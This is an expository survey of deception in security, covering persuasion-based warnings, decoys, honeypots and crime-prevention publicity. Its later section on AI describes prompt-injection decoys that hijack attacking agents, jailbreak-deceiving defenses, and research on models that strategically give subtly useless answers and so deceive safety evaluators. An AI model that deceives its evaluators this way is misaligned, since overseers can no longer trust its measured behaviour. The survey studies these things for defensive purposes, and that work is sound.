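A reputation for deception might also help defenders. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes the Tularosa Study, a controlled experiment with red teamers, who attack computer systems to test them. Those who believed deception was present were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt. The belief may not have caused the confusion, since people who were already confused may have been quicker to suspect deception.

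A government that publicly lies to attackers also lies to its citizens. Smith, Mansfield and Klaiber (2010), in *Do Citizens Want the Truth about Terrorist Threats Regardless of the Consequences?*, surveyed 1,901 adults in 33 American metropolitan areas in December 2009, and another 482 in four of those areas the following April. Each person read one of three scenarios. In two, the government had foiled a terrorist plot, against airports or against the card-payment system, and could keep the details of the arrests secret to protect its methods. In the third, terrorists had caused a plane crash, and the government could tell the public it had another cause, to prevent a panic that might ruin the airlines.

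In the first survey, 83 percent of those who read about the plane crash wanted the government to announce the truth, compared with 23 and 24 percent of those who read about the two foiled plots. The figures were almost the same in the second survey, even though a man had tried to blow up a flight to Detroit between the two surveys. Smith and colleagues also varied the chance that disclosure would do harm, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5. People were somewhat more likely to favor disclosure when the chance was lowest, but most of those who read about the crash wanted the truth announced even when it was higher.

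Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of information, and conclude that people particularly want to know about threats to airlines. But only the crash scenario involved telling the public something false, so people may have been objecting to the lie, and the survey cannot separate these explanations. The scenarios also differed in whether an attack had succeeded and in whether secrecy would protect an industry or the police's methods. The survey did not measure how much trust a government loses when its citizens discover a lie. Its respondents might also have been more forgiving of a false claim about how many guards an airport has.

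## Partial disclosure and announced enforcement

The false signs in the last section hurt protected owners because each unprotected owner decided for herself whether to put one up. A single authority that issues all the signs, such as a police force, could instead decide in advance how often an unprotected target gets one, and tell attackers the rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that such a rule can influence people even when they know how it works and why it was chosen.

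In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would convict no one without evidence and 30 percent of defendants with perfect evidence. The prosecutor must report the result of his investigation honestly, but he can choose what to investigate. His best choice is a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The test then points to guilt in 60 percent of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent.

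### A rule for when to warn

In the earlier example, 50 of the 100 targets are protected and each target has its own attacker. Suppose the authority puts warnings on all 50 protected targets and on 10 randomly chosen unprotected ones. An attacker who sees a warning then believes that his target is protected with probability 50/60, or 5/6. At that probability he is indifferent between attacking and staying away, and by the usual assumption he stays away. (With nine extra warnings, he would strictly prefer to stay away.) Attackers therefore spare 60 targets, compared with 50 if only protected targets have warnings, and the expected number of successful attacks falls from 40 to 32.

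| Protected targets | Successful attacks with no warnings | With warnings at protected targets only | With the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| 80 | 32 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 90 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Under the best rule, the authority can issue six warnings for every five protected targets. If it protects 80 of the 100 targets, it can put warnings on 96. If it protects 90, it can put warnings on all 100, but then attackers learn no more than they would if it issued none.

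When bluffers had to pay 40 for a sign, 41 attacks succeeded. The authority's commitment not to add more false warnings gives attackers reason to obey its warnings, which prevents nine of those attacks and leaves 32. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit does at least as well as it would in any other communication game, so rational attackers would succeed at least 32 times here, whatever the owners said or showed.

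They also find that optimal rules tend to share two properties. First, a receiver who acts against the sender's wishes is certain of the facts. An attacker who sees no warning, for example, knows the target is unprotected, because leaving a protected target without a warning would waste its deterrent value. Second, a receiver who does what the sender wants is only just persuaded, because a warning more convincing than necessary could have covered another unprotected target.

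Instead of bluffing, the authority can publish a list of 60 targets and truthfully state that 50 of them are protected. Attackers learn the same from this partial disclosure as from the warnings.

### Warning an attacker who has already chosen

*Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea to air marshals. With 99 marshals for 200 equally important flights, each flight has a 49.5 percent chance of carrying one. An attacker gains 1 if his flight has no marshal and loses 1 if it has one, so he expects to gain 0.01 and attacks, though one more marshal would have deterred him. The defender loses 2 if the attacked flight has no marshal and gains 1 if it has one, so she loses 0.515 on average.

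An announcement can reduce the defender's loss nearly as much as the missing marshal would. The captain announces a marshal on every flight that has one and on about 98 percent of those that don't. An attacker who has boarded and hears the announcement thinks a marshal is equally likely to be present or absent, and gives up. He attacks only if there is no announcement, which happens on one flight in a hundred, so the defender's average loss falls to 0.02.

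The attacker still gains 0.01 on average, and Xu and colleagues prove that the best rule never changes his average payoff. The rule prevents attacks that harm the defender but are worth nothing to the attacker. A zero-sum game has no such attacks, so the rule cannot help there, but the running example is not zero-sum.

A defender who profits from catching attackers may use the same method to attract them. Suppose she guards a target on 60 percent of days. If an attacker strikes when it is guarded, she gains 2 and he loses 1. If he strikes when it is unguarded, she loses 1 and he gains 1. Without disclosure, he expects to lose by attacking, so he stays away and she gets nothing. If she truthfully reveals the guard on a third of the guarded days, the target is guarded on half of the remaining days. He is then willing to attack on those days, and she gains an average of 0.4 per day over all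 days.

These results depend on when the attacker gets the message. In the model by Rabinovich and colleagues, he hears a public message before he picks a target. Messages about placement alone never help the defender in this model, because each message leaves him facing a set of coverage probabilities, and she could have committed to the best set without sending any message. The captain's announcement works because the attacker hears it only on the flight he has boarded. Xu and colleagues leave open what happens if he can watch several targets before choosing. In the running example, 100 attackers free to choose would all go to the 40 targets without warnings. If a target could be attacked more than once, they would succeed 80 times, compared with 50 if there were no warnings at all.

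Public messages can still help a defender who has private information besides where her guards are. Rabinovich and colleagues imagine a reserve with two rhinos. Each day the rhinos graze either in two lowland pastures or in two mountain pastures, with one rhino in each pasture. In one version of the example, they are in the lowlands on 55 percent of days. The ranger knows where they are and guards one of the two occupied pastures at random. A poacher gains 2 if he kills a rhino, loses 1 if the ranger catches him and loses 0.5 if he finds no rhino. The ranger loses 10 if a rhino is killed.

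| What the ranger tells the public | What the poacher does | Ranger's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always goes to the lowlands | 2.75 |
| Where the rhinos are | Always goes there | 5 |
| That they are in the lowlands, on 10 percent of days, and otherwise an ambiguous message | Goes only on those days | 0.5 |

The ranger sends the ambiguous message on every day the rhinos are in the mountains and on nine of every eleven days they are in the lowlands. A poacher who hears it therefore thinks the two locations are equally likely and expects to gain nothing from a trip. The ranger does best by revealing the rhinos' location on the remaining lowland days, although revealing it every day would be worse than saying nothing.

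In 2,475 randomly generated games, Rabinovich and colleagues found that such messages helped more when the defender had more kinds of private information and when the two sides' payoffs were less opposed. They suggest that the improvement exceeds 40 percent in at least half of all games. That percentage depends on their arbitrary choice to first add 0.5 to every payoff to make them all positive.

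### Whether attackers know and trust the rule

Kamenica (2019) writes in a survey of this research that the theory concerns people who understand how the information is generated and respond to it rationally. For the theory to apply, an attacker must therefore know the rule and believe the defender follows it.

She has a reason not to, because once attackers trust the warnings, each extra one on an unprotected target saves its owner an average loss of 80. In *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking*, Hernández and Neeman (2022) study a city that sends drivers messages about its parking inspectors. They argue that the city would keep to its rule because drivers who discovered a breach would stop believing its messages.

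Small breaches may be hard to discover, however. Finding an unprotected target with a warning does not prove a breach, because the rule allows ten of them. If the authority secretly raised the number to 15, only 77 percent of warned targets would be protected, and attackers would do better to ignore every warning. But someone who checked 12 warned targets would expect to find two unprotected under the rule and about three under the breach, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

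Outside checks can make a commitment more credible. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to American prosecutors, who are legally required to disclose evidence that favors the accused, and to medical researchers, who register a trial's design before enrolling anyone. Logs of the ranger's activities let outsiders verify them later. A police force could similarly let an auditor compare its warnings with its patrol records.

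Even an honest defender who uses the best rule has little room for error in how attackers judge her warnings. If attackers think that one warning in four is false, when the true figure is one in six, each expects to gain 5 and attacks. Fifty attacks then succeed, as many as with no warnings. She can leave more room for error by placing five extra warnings instead of ten. About 91 percent of warned targets are then protected, and 36 attacks succeed, still fewer than the 40 under full disclosure.

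Attackers may also ignore warnings when they know the rule. In Cranford and colleagues' online experiment, which used a rule of this kind, players ignored roughly 70 percent of warnings, whether or not they knew how often the warnings were false.

If attackers in the running example ignored 70 percent of the rule's warnings, about 45 attacks would succeed. That is more than the 40 that succeed when all warnings are true and every attacker obeys them, but fewer than the 47 that succeed when all warnings are true and attackers ignore 70 percent of them. False warnings therefore help only if they don't make the true ones much less credible. The rule does better than true warnings that everybody obeys only if attackers ignore fewer than 44 percent of its warnings.

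Hernández and Neeman accept that drivers are probably less rational than their model assumes, but argue that people respond to messages even without working out their implications, and that a city would probably not do badly by using the messages that are best in theory. This is reasonable for parking, where a failed warning does little harm, but a defender facing more dangerous attackers has better reason to leave a margin for error.

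### Announcing where the police are

A police force that wants to deter speeding can reveal where its patrols are or keep their locations secret. Edward Lazear set out when each is better in a working paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004). Secrecy is better when police are abundant or the fine is high relative to the benefit of speeding, because drivers then obey the law everywhere.

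Suppose patrols cover 20 of a road's 100 stretches, and a driver gains 5 on each stretch where he speeds.

| Fine | If the patrols are secret | If the police announce the patrolled stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | He expects to pay 6 per stretch and obeys on all 100 | He obeys on 20 |
| 20 | He expects to pay 4 per stretch and speeds on all 100 | He obeys on 20 |

When drivers are hard to deter, the police should concentrate the threat of enforcement where it can work. Lazear was mainly interested in exams, where a teacher can choose whether to announce what the test will cover. Students who find learning hard learn more if they know the questions, while those who learn easily will study everything if they don't know the questions. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the published version, states generally that incentives need to be concentrated for people who find the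 desired action burdensome.

Bayesian persuasion adds an option between the two columns. With the fine at 20, the police can name 80 stretches and say that 20 of them have patrols. A driver who disobeys on any of these stretches expects to pay 5, which equals his gain, so he is willing to obey on all 80.

Hernández and Neeman's parking example has the same structure. A driver parks illegally if she thinks the chance of a fine is below 1/3, and inspectors are nearby only 1/4 of the time. If the city says nothing, it never deters her. If it always tells her whether an inspector is nearby, it deters her 1/4 of the time. Its best rule is to announce a high risk whenever an inspector is nearby and two thirds of the time when none is. The chance of a fine after an announcement is then exactly 1/3, which is just enough to deter her, so the city deters her 3/4 of the time. It could make these announcements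 on electronic street signs, a website or an app.

The rest of the time, the city announces that enforcement is "as usual", which an informed driver will read as permission to park illegally. Hernández and Neeman compare this to a moratorium on enforcement, and note that residents of Tel Aviv widely believe the city doesn't enforce parking rules from Friday evening to Saturday evening. A city may be reluctant to admit such a policy, but in the model the moratorium makes the warnings at other times credible.

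Full disclosure is sometimes better than vague messages. In another of their examples, a city has a minor and a major location, where illegal parking does damage of 1/4 and 1 respectively. Deterring it takes half a unit of inspectors at the minor location and a whole unit at the major one. The city has no inspectors on a quarter of days, half a unit on half of days and a whole unit on the remaining quarter. If it says nothing, drivers expect half a unit, so it can deter them only at the minor location, and the average damage is 1. No rule with only two messages achieves less damage. If the city reveals each day how many inspectors it has, the average damage falls to 7/8, because it can protect the major location on days when it has a whole unit.

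### Random crackdowns

The police can also vary enforcement itself through crackdowns, in which they concentrate on certain places, times or groups for a while and tell people in advance. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) give the examples of sobriety checkpoints, announced patrols on particular highways and drives against drug dealing in particular neighborhoods. Some criminologists explain crackdowns as a psychological bluff, in which a temporary show of force makes people overestimate their risk. An earlier draft of their paper, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (2005), shows that police who want to minimize crime may choose random crackdowns even if they fool nobody.

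In the parking example, inspectors who are around 1/4 of the time every day deter nobody. If the city instead chooses three days in four at random and announces that it will send all its inspectors on those days and none on the others, the risk of inspection on the chosen days rises to 1/3 and drivers park legally. The city gets legal parking 3/4 of the time, the same as with the best messages, but drivers have no ambiguous announcement to interpret.

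Whether this helps depends on how drivers differ. For example, a city might give every offender a 20 percent chance of a fine every day, or a 40 percent chance every other day and no chance on the days between.

| | Drivers deterred by a 20 percent risk | Drivers deterred by a 40 percent risk | Average deterred with even enforcement | Average deterred with crackdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 10 percent | 60 percent | 10 percent | 30 percent |
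| City B | 50 percent | 60 percent | 50 percent | 30 percent |

Crackdowns help in City A, where most drivers ignore a small risk, but do harm in City B, where a small risk already deters most of the drivers who can be deterred. Whether ambiguous messages help also depends on how people respond, so a defender who doesn't know how they would respond may choose the wrong policy. *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry* (2022) extends the security models to the case where the defender is unsure of the attacker's payoffs and the attacker is unsure where the defender has placed her defenses.

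Hernández and Neeman think real populations often resemble City A, but acknowledge that there is little evidence. They cite a 1974 experiment in Kansas City, where doubling police patrols had almost no effect on street crime, and a later one in Minneapolis, where doubling patrols at small "hot spots" cut total crime by 6 to 13 percent. This fits the idea that enforcement must reach a critical level. But the experiments covered areas of very different size, and a real effect may have been too small to detect across a whole city. They also cite a laboratory study of gambles in which the share of people choosing the safer option rose slowly at first, then steeply, as the risk increased, but those people were not deciding whether to break a law.

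Eeckhout, Persico and Todd compared their theory with traffic data from the Belgian police and found support for several of its implications. If police choose crackdowns because they work, the pattern of crackdowns is evidence about police behavior as well as about drivers.

Hernández and Neeman doubt that ambiguous messages are practical against street crime, because it is unclear how police could suggest that they are nearby without sending a patrol, and a patrol reveals where they are. They expect messages to work better for parking, tax evasion and, to some extent, speeding, where people can't easily tell whether the rules are being enforced. They also think messages suit offenses that are unlikely to move elsewhere.

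### Fixed and rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

Drivers often discover enforcement without an announcement, by passing a checkpoint or hearing about it. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo, Daniel Keniston and Nina Singh studied this in a randomized trial of drunk-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Some police stations kept their checkpoint at the location that seemed best, while others rotated it among three locations. The rotating checkpoints reduced accidents and deaths at night, but the fixed ones had no significant effect. The researchers found evidence that drivers learned about the checkpoints and responded strategically.

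A fixed checkpoint is in effect an announced one, but Lazear's advice for people who are hard to deter doesn't apply when drivers can avoid the checkpoint. The driver in the speeding example has to use the patrolled stretches, so he at least slows down there, whereas a drunk driver who knows where the checkpoint is can take another road. With three equally good roads, a fixed checkpoint leaves two without police, while a rotating one gives him a one in three chance of meeting the police whichever he takes.

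## Decoys and false targets

A decoy makes an attacker guess which target is real, whereas a rotating checkpoint makes a drunk driver guess which road the police are on. Decoys also differ from bluffs. A homeowner who puts up an alarm sign but has no alarm is bluffing, because she changes only what she claims about her house. If she puts a fake safe in the bedroom as a decoy, she gives a burglar something else to attack, and he may waste time on it even if he knows that some safes are fakes.

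Pawlick and colleagues build on a distinction from military studies between "hiding the real" and "showing the false". Decoys can do both, because a real target is harder to find among many false ones.

In the running example, an attack on an unprotected target wins the attacker 80 on average and costs him 30. Suppose the owner adds two decoys that look just like the real target. If the attacker knows this and can make only one attempt, he expects to win 80/3, or about 27, so he does not attack. If he thinks all three targets are real, he attacks, and succeeds 27 percent of the time. The owner therefore wants him to know that two of the targets are false, but not which two. Unlike a bluff, which fails once the attacker knows it is false, a decoy may work better when he knows that decoys exist.

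The defender needs four decoys, rather than two, to deter an attacker who can attack one target after another. This assumes that the attacker can recognize a decoy once he has attacked it and gets only one try at the real target. Each decoy he eliminates raises the chance that the next target he attacks is the real one.

### The cost of false targets

A defender who spends money on decoys has less left to protect the real target. Levitin and Hausken (2009) analyze this tradeoff in *False targets efficiency in defense strategy*. In their model, the defender has a single object that an attacker can destroy. The defender divides her budget between protecting the object and deploying false targets that the attacker cannot tell from it, and the attacker decides how many targets to attack.

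A constructed example shows the trade-off. Each side has 10 units to spend, and each decoy costs 1. The defender spends whatever is left on protecting the real target, and the attacker spreads his effort evenly over all the targets. With H decoys, the real target has 10 − H units of protection and faces 10/(H + 1) units of attack effort. The simple contest success function then gives the attacker a chance of

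10 / [10 + (H + 1)(10 − H)].

| Decoys | Protection of the real target | Attack effort against it | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The first decoy halves the effort against the real target and reduces its protection by only a tenth. Each later decoy diverts less effort and takes away a larger share of the remaining protection. Nine decoys are no better than none, and a tenth decoy would leave the real target unprotected. If each decoy took away half as much protection, the defender would do best with nine or ten, and the attacker's chance of success would fall to 0.15.

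Striking fewer targets doesn't help the attacker in this example. If he strikes half as many, he is half as likely to include the real one. He puts twice the effort into each target he strikes, but because of diminishing returns, this less than doubles his chance of destroying the real one if he strikes it.

An attacker can do better by concentrating on fewer targets when large efforts are disproportionately effective. Suppose the contest function uses the square of each side's effort. Against four decoys, the attacker would succeed with probability 0.10 if he struck all five targets, but 0.16 if he picked two at random. *Preventive strike vs. false targets and protection in defense strategy* considers both attackers who strike every target and those who strike only some, and also lets the defender spend money on striking first.

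### When attackers can recognize or remove decoys

If the attacker recognizes all four decoys, he can put his 10 units against the defender's 6 at the real target, and he succeeds with probability 0.625. In that case the defender would have done better to buy no decoys. Four decoys help on average if the chance that the attacker recognizes them all is below two thirds, assuming that he otherwise recognizes none.

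An attacker may also be able to remove decoys without recognizing them first. Levitin and Hausken (2011), in *Is it wise to protect false targets?*, assume that false targets take much less effort to destroy than real ones. The attacker can then strike twice, first with minimal effort to destroy as many false targets as possible, and then with all his remaining effort on the surviving targets. In the constructed example, suppose one unit of effort spread over the five targets destroys all four decoys. The attacker then has 9 units left against the defender's 6, which gives him a 0.6 chance of destroying the real target.

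The defender could respond by making some decoys harder to destroy, which leaves her less money for the real target. *Is it wise to leave some false targets unprotected?* (Levitin and Hausken, 2013) studies how she should make this choice.

### Decoys as alarms

Defenders of computer networks use decoys to distract, detect and study intruders. A honeypot is a decoy computer system that lures attackers and records what they do. A honeytoken is a fake password or key that reveals an intruder who uses it. Unused network addresses can also help detect intruders. IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, which features Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos, suggests routing a network's unused internal addresses to a single place and investigating anyone who scans them.

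Alarms on decoys are useful because legitimate users rarely have a reason to touch a decoy. They also work quickly. If half the machines on a network are decoys, an intruder who can't tell which has a 97 percent chance of touching at least one among the first five machines he tries.

A defender can also make a real machine look like a honeypot, hoping attackers will avoid it. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) mentions earlier work on such "fake honeypots". Unlike a decoy, a fake honeypot adds no new target, so it is closer to a bluff.

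### Professional testers on a network with decoys

The Tularosa Study, mentioned in the section on bluffing, tested how skilled attackers respond to decoys. More than 130 professional red teamers each attacked their own copy of a simulated company network with 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. For some of them, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered network scans almost exactly as real machines would but could not be broken into. The researchers also told some red teamers that the network might contain deception. They changed these conditions on the second day, so the comparison of the four groups below uses only results from the first day.

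*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the results for 123 of the testers. The table's last column shows the number of detected attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit, against real machines.

| Group | Testers | Successful exploits reported per tester | EternalBlue alerts on real machines per tester |
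|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Testers who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successes. They also entered fewer commands aimed at real machines, an average of about 23 compared with 32 for testers who faced no decoys. Of the commands that named a particular machine, 52 percent named a decoy, about what one would expect if the testers could not tell decoys from real machines. Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

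Evidence that the decoys prevented theft is weaker. Thirteen testers who faced no decoys took valuable files, compared with six who faced them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The warning changed how testers treated the decoys. Warned testers first touched a decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned testers. They also aimed a common attack tool at twice as many decoys. But only 11 of them tried to log in to one, compared with 22 of the unwarned testers. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think that the warned testers went looking for the deception, and one of them reported wasting a lot of time on this.

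The unwarned testers seem to have wasted more effort on attacks that could not succeed. They received 3,015 failure messages from EternalBlue, nearly three times as many as any other group. In pilot studies, unwarned testers had blamed such failures on their tools or their own skills. A defender who wants to keep intruders busy may therefore prefer not to mention her decoys. But the warned testers made the fewest detected EternalBlue attempts against real machines, so she may do better to mention the decoys if she mainly wants to protect those machines.

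A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, although some warned testers blamed their failures on deception that did not exist. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the simulated network had too few ordinary faults for attackers to mistake for traps, and that a warning would work better on a real network.

Only one of the 123 testers correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for decoys. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," the tester wrote. But the testers had only a day, and more than half said their usual assignments last a week or longer. They also faced no consequences if caught. The researchers made many comparisons and left out most of the nonsignificant results, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance.

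### Decoys against AI attackers

Attackers now use AI agents, programs in which a language model plans an attack and carries it out with little human help. The first decoys for these agents mostly relied on prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text an agent reads. According to the overview in *Say Shibboleth* (2026), one such system, Mantis, can lead an agent to compromise its operator's computer. But developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection, so newer decoys feed the agent false evidence instead.

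Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, combined decoys with a full, isolated copy of the application under attack. Before the attack, a language model read the application's code, predicted where an attacker would probe, and designed fake pages and credentials. During the attack, a simple program monitored the traffic. If a visitor opened a decoy, used a fake credential or sent an attack to one of the predicted places, the program treated the visitor as an attacker and sent all of that visitor's later requests to the copy, which held a fake secret.

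They tested this against two AI attackers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX. ARTEX is an attack program that criminals and spies had used within weeks of its release in July 2026.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised without decoys | With decoys and the isolated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used to design the defense | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
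| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

The defense mostly redirected ARTEX's attacks instead of making them fail. ARTEX broke into the decoy copy of the application in 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The defense typically identified ARTEX as an attacker within half a minute, after five or six requests. An attack that worked before then would have hit the real application.

Roh and colleagues did not compare their system with one that simply blocks a visitor once it has identified him, which might have protected the real application just as well. A copy might work better because a blocked attacker knows he has been caught and may return under another identity, whereas a deceived one may keep attacking the copy. But the experiment did not test attackers who change identity. Each run in the results is also a single attempt at a task, so repeating the runs could change the figures.

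ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs against this defense and a more elaborate version of it. In five of those 30 runs, it labeled another item as a decoy in the same report. It became suspicious when it found inconsistencies, such as a leaked password that did not work. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. Both attackers were instructed to be skeptical of convenient shortcuts, but this general warning did not prevent ARTEX's false reports.

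Attackers detect honeypots much more reliably when they know the specific signs to look for. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) explained the telltale signs of known honeypots to some AI attackers. These attackers identified 97 percent of the honeypots and rarely mistook a real service for a fake. Attackers without the explanation identified 19 percent, although they saw nearly the same evidence.

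In the constructed example, an attacker who recognized each decoy independently with probability 0.97 would recognize all four 89 percent of the time. This is above the two-thirds limit, so the defender would be better off without decoys. Together with the Tularosa results, this suggests that a defender can safely reveal that she uses decoys, but not how to recognize them. The honeypots in the Rouxii study were open-source products, and researchers had already published the signs that identify them. A decoy built for one application may be harder to spot.

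An attacker who recognizes some decoys can avoid them when choosing targets. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, gave an AI attacker a limited budget and a mix of 8 honeypots and 12 real vulnerable machines. The attacker's policy was to skip machines that looked like honeypots and abandon any that it later came to suspect. They report that this policy let it use its budget effectively. Such a policy might also make fake honeypots, which are real machines made to look like honeypots, more useful to defenders, because the attacker would skip them too.

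Language models may help defenders build better decoys too. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) surveys how attackers detect honeypots and where a model's simulated responses can and cannot hide the signs. Decoys are also becoming cheap. In the experiment by Roh and colleagues, planning the decoys for an application typically cost between $2.00 and $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes.

### False successes from AI systems

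Defenders of AI systems can also use decoys. People who want a system to help with something harmful use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. When the system refuses, they know the attempt has failed and can try another wording. Some attackers automate this search, using a second model to judge each reply and stopping when it labels one a success. A decoy reply that looks like a success but contains nothing harmful can end the search early.

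*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes ProAct, a system that detects harmful requests and answers them with harmless text on the same topic that appears to comply. For example, it may encode innocuous text in Morse code or emoji so that the attacker's judge classifies the hidden content as dangerous. ProAct also uses its own judge to check that the reply is convincing enough.

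In *HoneyTrap*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a system meant to waste the time of attackers who build up to a harmful request over several messages. It gives delayed, vague or misleading answers that seem to make progress. They report that in tests on four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, it reduced the success rate of attacks by an average of 68.77 percent compared with other leading defenses, and that attackers used more resources. The four models were well behind the best ones by the time the study appeared, and the attacks came from 100 adversarial conversations that the researchers had built themselves.

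A false success fools an attacker for longer when it is harder to check. He can try a fake password in seconds, but may need days and expensive materials to discover that technical instructions don't work. He might also ask another AI system the same question and compare the answers.

Some models give false answers without a special defense. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLM* shows that leading models can develop a preference for answering harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong or useless in practice. These answers work like a honeypot for malicious users, but they also deceive safety testers. A tester who counts harmful-sounding answers may overestimate how much dangerous help a model gives, or conclude that a jailbreak works when it doesn't. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, can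 detect these false answers, but outside testers usually lack access to that activity.

### Honest users who receive false answers

An honest employee has little reason to log in to a decoy server, but many honest people ask an AI system the same questions as criminals. Biasini points out that it is hard to support legitimate security research while stopping criminals from doing the same thing. Harmless requests and attacks can be very similar. In the research on HoneyTrap, one example of a harmless request asks for an article about a politician's substance abuse, while one of the attacks ends by requesting an article asserting that a president is an addict.

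Even an accurate detector may deceive many honest users, because there are so many more of them. Suppose a system receives a million requests a day, and one in 1,000 is an attempt at misuse. Its detector catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags one honest request in 1,000. It then gives false answers to 950 misusers and 999 honest users. If only one request in 10,000 were misuse, it would deceive more than ten honest users for every misuser. (These figures are invented, and real rates may be very different.)

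If the system refused these requests instead, honest users would know they hadn't received an answer and could look elsewhere. A user who receives a false answer may act on it. A network administrator might install a repair that doesn't work, or a nurse might rely on wrong information about a poison. Misleading misusers is therefore better than refusing them only if the additional harm it prevents outweighs the additional harm to honest users.

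Li and colleagues claim that their system wastes attackers' resources without affecting harmless requests, but they tested it on only 100 harmless conversations, too few to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000. Roh and colleagues had an automated visitor browse their applications normally in 117 runs, and their program never sent it to the fake copy. But the visitor only followed links, whereas real users also log in, search and upload files, which can look more like an attack. The program never moved anyone back, so a user mistaken for an attacker would have stayed on the fake copy. Roh and colleagues advise operators to expect some false positives and to keep a way of returning users to the real application.

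False answers can also harm users who never receive one. Educated Guesswork (2026) notes that anyone who uses a model on a provider's servers has to trust the provider to give appropriate answers. If users learn that a system sometimes gives false answers on purpose, they may doubt its true ones, especially on sensitive subjects. Disclosing the practice would let both honest users and misusers know to check the answers they receive.

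A developer can reduce the risk to honest users by requiring stronger evidence of an attack before deceiving anyone. An honest user is unlikely to use a planted password by accident but might ask how a poison works. The developer could reserve deception for cases like the planted password and openly refuse requests like the question about poison.

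## Publicity for crime prevention measures

Offenders act on what they believe, so crime may fall when they hear about a prevention measure, which can be weeks before it starts. A burglar who hears that the police are about to increase patrols, for example, may stop before the patrols begin. Smith, Clarke and Pease (2002), in *Anticipatory Benefits in Crime Prevention*, call this early fall an anticipatory benefit.

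If such falls are common and publicity causes them, the police can prevent some crime very cheaply. Many evaluations would also be wrong, because they compare crime before and after a measure's starting date and include the early fall in the "before" period.

### Crime that falls before a measure starts

In one example from the review, crime in Vancouver commuter parking lots fell after the announcement of a bicycle patrol but before the patrol began, and did not rise immediately when it ended. In the English town of Burnley, recorded crime began to fall a month before the first street camera went up. Most of the decline came with the first few cameras, and the last three quarters brought little further improvement.

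To find out how common this is, Smith and colleagues collected 142 studies of prevention projects at 211 sites. Only 52 cases had enough detail to show whether crime fell early. Each report had to give the project's starting date and frequent crime figures from well before that date, and the project's effects had to be separable from those of other projects. Crime fell early in 22 of the 52 cases, and seven of those reports gave a reason or enough information to suggest one.

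These figures show that early falls are not rare, but they don't show that prevention projects cause them. If crime went up and down at random, it would be falling just before about half of starting dates. Smith and colleagues did not compare their 42 percent with what chance would produce.

### Other reasons for an early fall

The review lists ten possible explanations, several of them statistical. The simplest is smoothing, which replaces each month's figure with an average of neighboring months. Suppose an area has 90 burglaries a month until a scheme starts and 60 a month afterward. A three-month average centered on the last month before the start is (90 + 90 + 60)/3 = 80, so the graph shows the fall starting a month too early. Smith and colleagues dismiss smoothing as a major factor because it can shift a fall by only a short time.

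Seasonal changes in crime can also mislead. Officials tend to act when crime is at its worst, so a scheme may start just as crime was about to fall anyway. Regression to the mean has a similar effect over longer periods, because an area with exceptionally high crime has usually had some bad luck as well as a lasting problem, and the bad luck is unlikely to continue. The police may also record too many crimes while applying for funding, then return to normal. The official start date may be wrong too, because some parts of a scheme began earlier.

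Preparing a prevention measure can also reduce crime without any publicity. Workers who install street lights also keep an eye on the street, officers learn about local crime by surveying residents, and officers who want a project to succeed may work harder before it begins. Only two of the ten explanations for an early fall in crime depend on what offenders believe. Offenders may think that new equipment is already working, or publicity and rumor may convince them that there are hidden measures. Clarke and Eck write that offenders often do believe measures are in force before they are, and that the police can deliberately encourage this. But an early fall in crime is not enough to show that offenders believed this.

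### Burglary schemes in England

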